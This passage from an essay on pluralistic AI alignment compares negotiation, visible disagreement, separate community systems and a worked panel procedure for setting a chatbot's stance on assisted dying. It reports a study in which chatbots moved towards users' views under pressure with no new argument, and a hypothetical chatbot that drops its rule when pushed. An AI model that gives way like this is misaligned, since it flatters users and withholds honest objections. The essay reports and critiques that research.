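Real negotiation is also slow. Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems follow simple rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. They tested this with four models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. Following rules used little text but often gave the wrong answer in the hard cases, where breaking a rule would benefit everyone affected. Simulated negotiation was almost always right but used the most text, and letting the model choose its method fell in between.

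The researchers wrote both the cases and the correct answers, so the test shows that models can reason in this way but not that real stakeholders would accept the results. The hard cases also had solutions that benefited everyone, which may not exist when values conflict.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer three options for when people can't agree. Developers could follow the agreement that people would hypothetically reach, run separate systems where these have little effect on outsiders, or settle for minimum safety standards. The first option loses much of the approach's appeal, because nobody has consented to a hypothetical agreement and the person who models the negotiators largely determines what they agree to.

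Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object even to real negotiations, because parties with harmful values may agree on a harmful standard. They would require any agreement to meet a fixed minimum, which is that the system be competent, accurate, honest and lawful. This would stop a panel from making a chatbot misstate the law on assisted dying, but it would not settle whether the chatbot should take a side, since Kazeev and Phan leave open any value trade-offs that meet the minimum.

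### The case for keeping disagreement visible

A chatbot can express every view to somebody and still hide the disagreement from each user. If it tells supporters of assisted dying that they are right, and tells opponents the same, its answers are diverse overall, but no user ever meets an objection. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that pluralistic alignment should prevent this. They ask for three behaviours:

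- **Scoping:** the model makes clear that a view is one of several, or that its own knowledge is limited.
- **Signalling:** it names the opposing view or the evidence against what the user has said.
- **Repair:** it changes its position only for a reason, such as new evidence, and not because the user insists.

To test for these, they wrote 198 prompts in which a user states a view and then pushes for agreement without offering a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view 73% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 81% of the time on a subset of 100 prompts. Both are older models. The user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the prompts, so some of this movement may have been harmless.

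The researchers also scored each reply to the user's pressure from 0 to 1, by multiplying marks for scoping, signalling and how the model handled the pressure. They report an average of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But only 11.6% of its replies at that stage showed scoping, and the others should score zero, so the average can't exceed 0.116 under the paper's formula. The rates of movement towards the user are safer to rely on than these scores.

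The finding matters even to a developer whose panel has chosen response B, because a balanced first answer is of little use if the chatbot abandons it as soon as the user writes "just agree with me".

Vishwarupe and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal: somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason to change position. Their rules favour reasons that a coder can back with a quotation, and they warn that such rules may treat deference to lived experience or an oral tradition as giving in. They also admit that showing people more disagreement gives them more work, and that a company could use this to avoid responsibility.

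Showing both sides of a disagreement also favours one camp. In the running example, 55 of the 100 annotators would rather have a chatbot that takes a side. A developer who insists on showing both sides overrules them, and has to justify that on grounds other than pluralism.

### The case for many systems

A developer could also stop looking for one answer that suits everyone. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would agree if they had enough time and information. They accept that better information and discussion can resolve some disagreements, but argue that others come from incompatible values and should be managed peacefully, as courts and legislatures do.

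They want communities to shape the AI systems they use, with authority spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which one company provides a base model and remains responsible for basic legal, ethical and safety safeguards, while communities and app developers adapt their own copies. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also recommends a variety of base models, so that the copies don't all inherit the same values.

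A campaign group's chatbot could take a side on assisted dying, and a public library's could set out both sides. Each of the 100 annotators could then use a chatbot that gives their favourite response, whereas a single chatbot with one fixed response can give at most 55 of them their favourite. This is compatible with negotiated standards, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour separate systems where the effects on outsiders are small.

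Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an extremist network could instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and that members of a community may leave others to correct its chatbot. They also acknowledge that people may find it too hard to leave a community whose chatbot they dislike. A patient, for example, rarely chooses a hospital for its chatbot.

The hardest problem is that some rules have to apply to every version. Letting any version explain how to obtain lethal drugs, for example, affects people far outside the community that runs it. Having many versions leaves fewer questions that need a common answer, but those questions are among the most disputed.

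### A combined procedure for the assisted-dying question

Suppose a developer needs one default for how a general chatbot responds when users ask whether assisted dying should be legal. The developer gives a panel authority to decide only whether the chatbot should take a side, set out both sides or decline to answer. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The developer first publishes its decision rule. It will adopt the response that the most panel members can accept as a rule for everyone, provided at least two-thirds accept it. If no response reaches two-thirds, it will keep the current default and report that the panel did not agree. The developer then recruits 200 adults at random. Half will discuss the question, and the other half will judge the responses twice without discussion, as a comparison group.

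**1. Private judgements.** Everyone ranks the three responses, says which ones are acceptable, rates a list of considerations and explains their ranking. In each group, 55 people rank A first and 45 rank B first.

**2. Human discussion.** The first hundred people meet in groups of ten for three hours. They receive balanced briefing materials and question doctors, lawyers and disabled people with opposing views. The developer may have used a simulated discussion to look for arguments missing from the briefing, but people with a stake in the issue check the results. The groups don't have to reach a verdict, because people often drop a group's verdict once they are alone.

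**3. Private judgements again.** Everyone repeats the first step. The first choices are now:

| | Discussion group, before | Discussion group, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (takes a side) | 55 | 46 | 55 | 53 |
| B (sets out both sides) | 45 | 51 | 45 | 47 |
| C (declines) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Support for A fell by 9 points with discussion and by 2 without it. The estimated effect of discussion is therefore 7 points, which could easily be due to chance. If 15 people left A and 6 switched to it in the discussion group, compared with 8 and 6 in the comparison group, the standard error is about 5.8 points. The true uncertainty is larger because people in the same discussion influence one another. The developer can report the panel's final view but shouldn't claim that discussion changed it.

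The developer also asks the discussion group which responses they could accept as a rule for everyone. B is acceptable to 82 people, A to 49 and C to 21, so B passes the two-thirds threshold.

**4. A published rule that keeps the split.** The developer publishes the following:

> The chatbot sets out the main arguments on both sides and does not volunteer a verdict. Of 100 panel members, 82 could accept this as a rule for everyone. It was the first choice of 51, while 46 preferred a chatbot that takes a side and 3 preferred one that declines. The most common objection was that balance can make weak arguments look strong. A new panel will review the rule in two years.

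The developer trains the chatbot to follow this rule and keeps the individual rankings for the next panel. The developer then tests the chatbot in 500 conversations. The chatbot follows the rule in 480 of them at first, but in only 390 after the user pushes it to take a side, so it needs more training.

A developer who wants to know whether the procedure worked should measure something at every step:

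| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Who declined to take part, and how the panel differs from the population |
| First private judgements | How consistently people answer when a question is repeated |
| Discussion | Who spoke, which considerations came up and which false claims went uncorrected |
| Second private judgements | Change compared with the comparison group, and whether people's preferences fit their considerations better |
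| Published rule | Whether the dissenters agree that it describes their objection fairly |
| Trained chatbot | How often it follows the rule, with and without pressure, and whether panel members recognise it as the rule they chose |

The discursive dilemma could still arise here. The panel might vote for the principle that a chatbot should never make a weak argument look strong, and also for a balanced response that sometimes does. The decision rule in this example gives priority to the vote on responses. The developer should also publish the conflict, so that the next panel knows what to discuss.

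### Cost, speed, manipulation and accountability

| | Aggregation | Supported deliberation | Simulated deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per judgement, but rises with the number of items | High per question | Low per run, plus the cost of checking it against people |
| Speed | Hours or days | Weeks or months, including recruitment | Minutes or hours |
| Ways to manipulate the result | Choosing the annotators or the alternatives | Slanting the briefing, the moderation or the draft statement | Rewording the prompts and rerunning until the result suits |
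| Who can object | Annotators, if they learn what the developer did with their answers | Participants, who have heard the reasons and can compare the outcome with them | Nobody took part, and the people described may not know |

At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, three hours of discussion among 100 people would cost $6,000, plus the cost of moderators, experts and recruitment. Half an hour of private judgements from the same people would cost $1,000. The developer can't afford a discussion for every prompt, but it may need only one for each disputed rule, and it can then apply that rule to millions of conversations.

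A simulation costs far less than either, but it saves nothing if the developer needs a new human panel to confirm the result for each new question.

Manipulation is possible in all three families, but it is easiest to hide in a simulation. A developer can rerun a simulation privately and at little cost until it gets the answer it wants. Doing the same with a human panel means paying for each attempt, and hundreds of participants know what happened. Publishing the prompts, personas and number of runs would help, especially if the developer commits to them in advance.

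Coyne points out that the choice of role also affects who is responsible for harm. Under extension, the developer remains fully responsible. Under evidence or authority, the developer can fairly say that it had good reason not to interfere with the annotators' judgement. But a developer that claims to have deferred to annotators while keeping control of the result engages in what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

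Simulated deliberation makes this especially tempting. A company could announce that a diverse panel debated its policy when it had written the personas, the instructions and the voting rule. The company would be as responsible for the policy as if it had used no panel.
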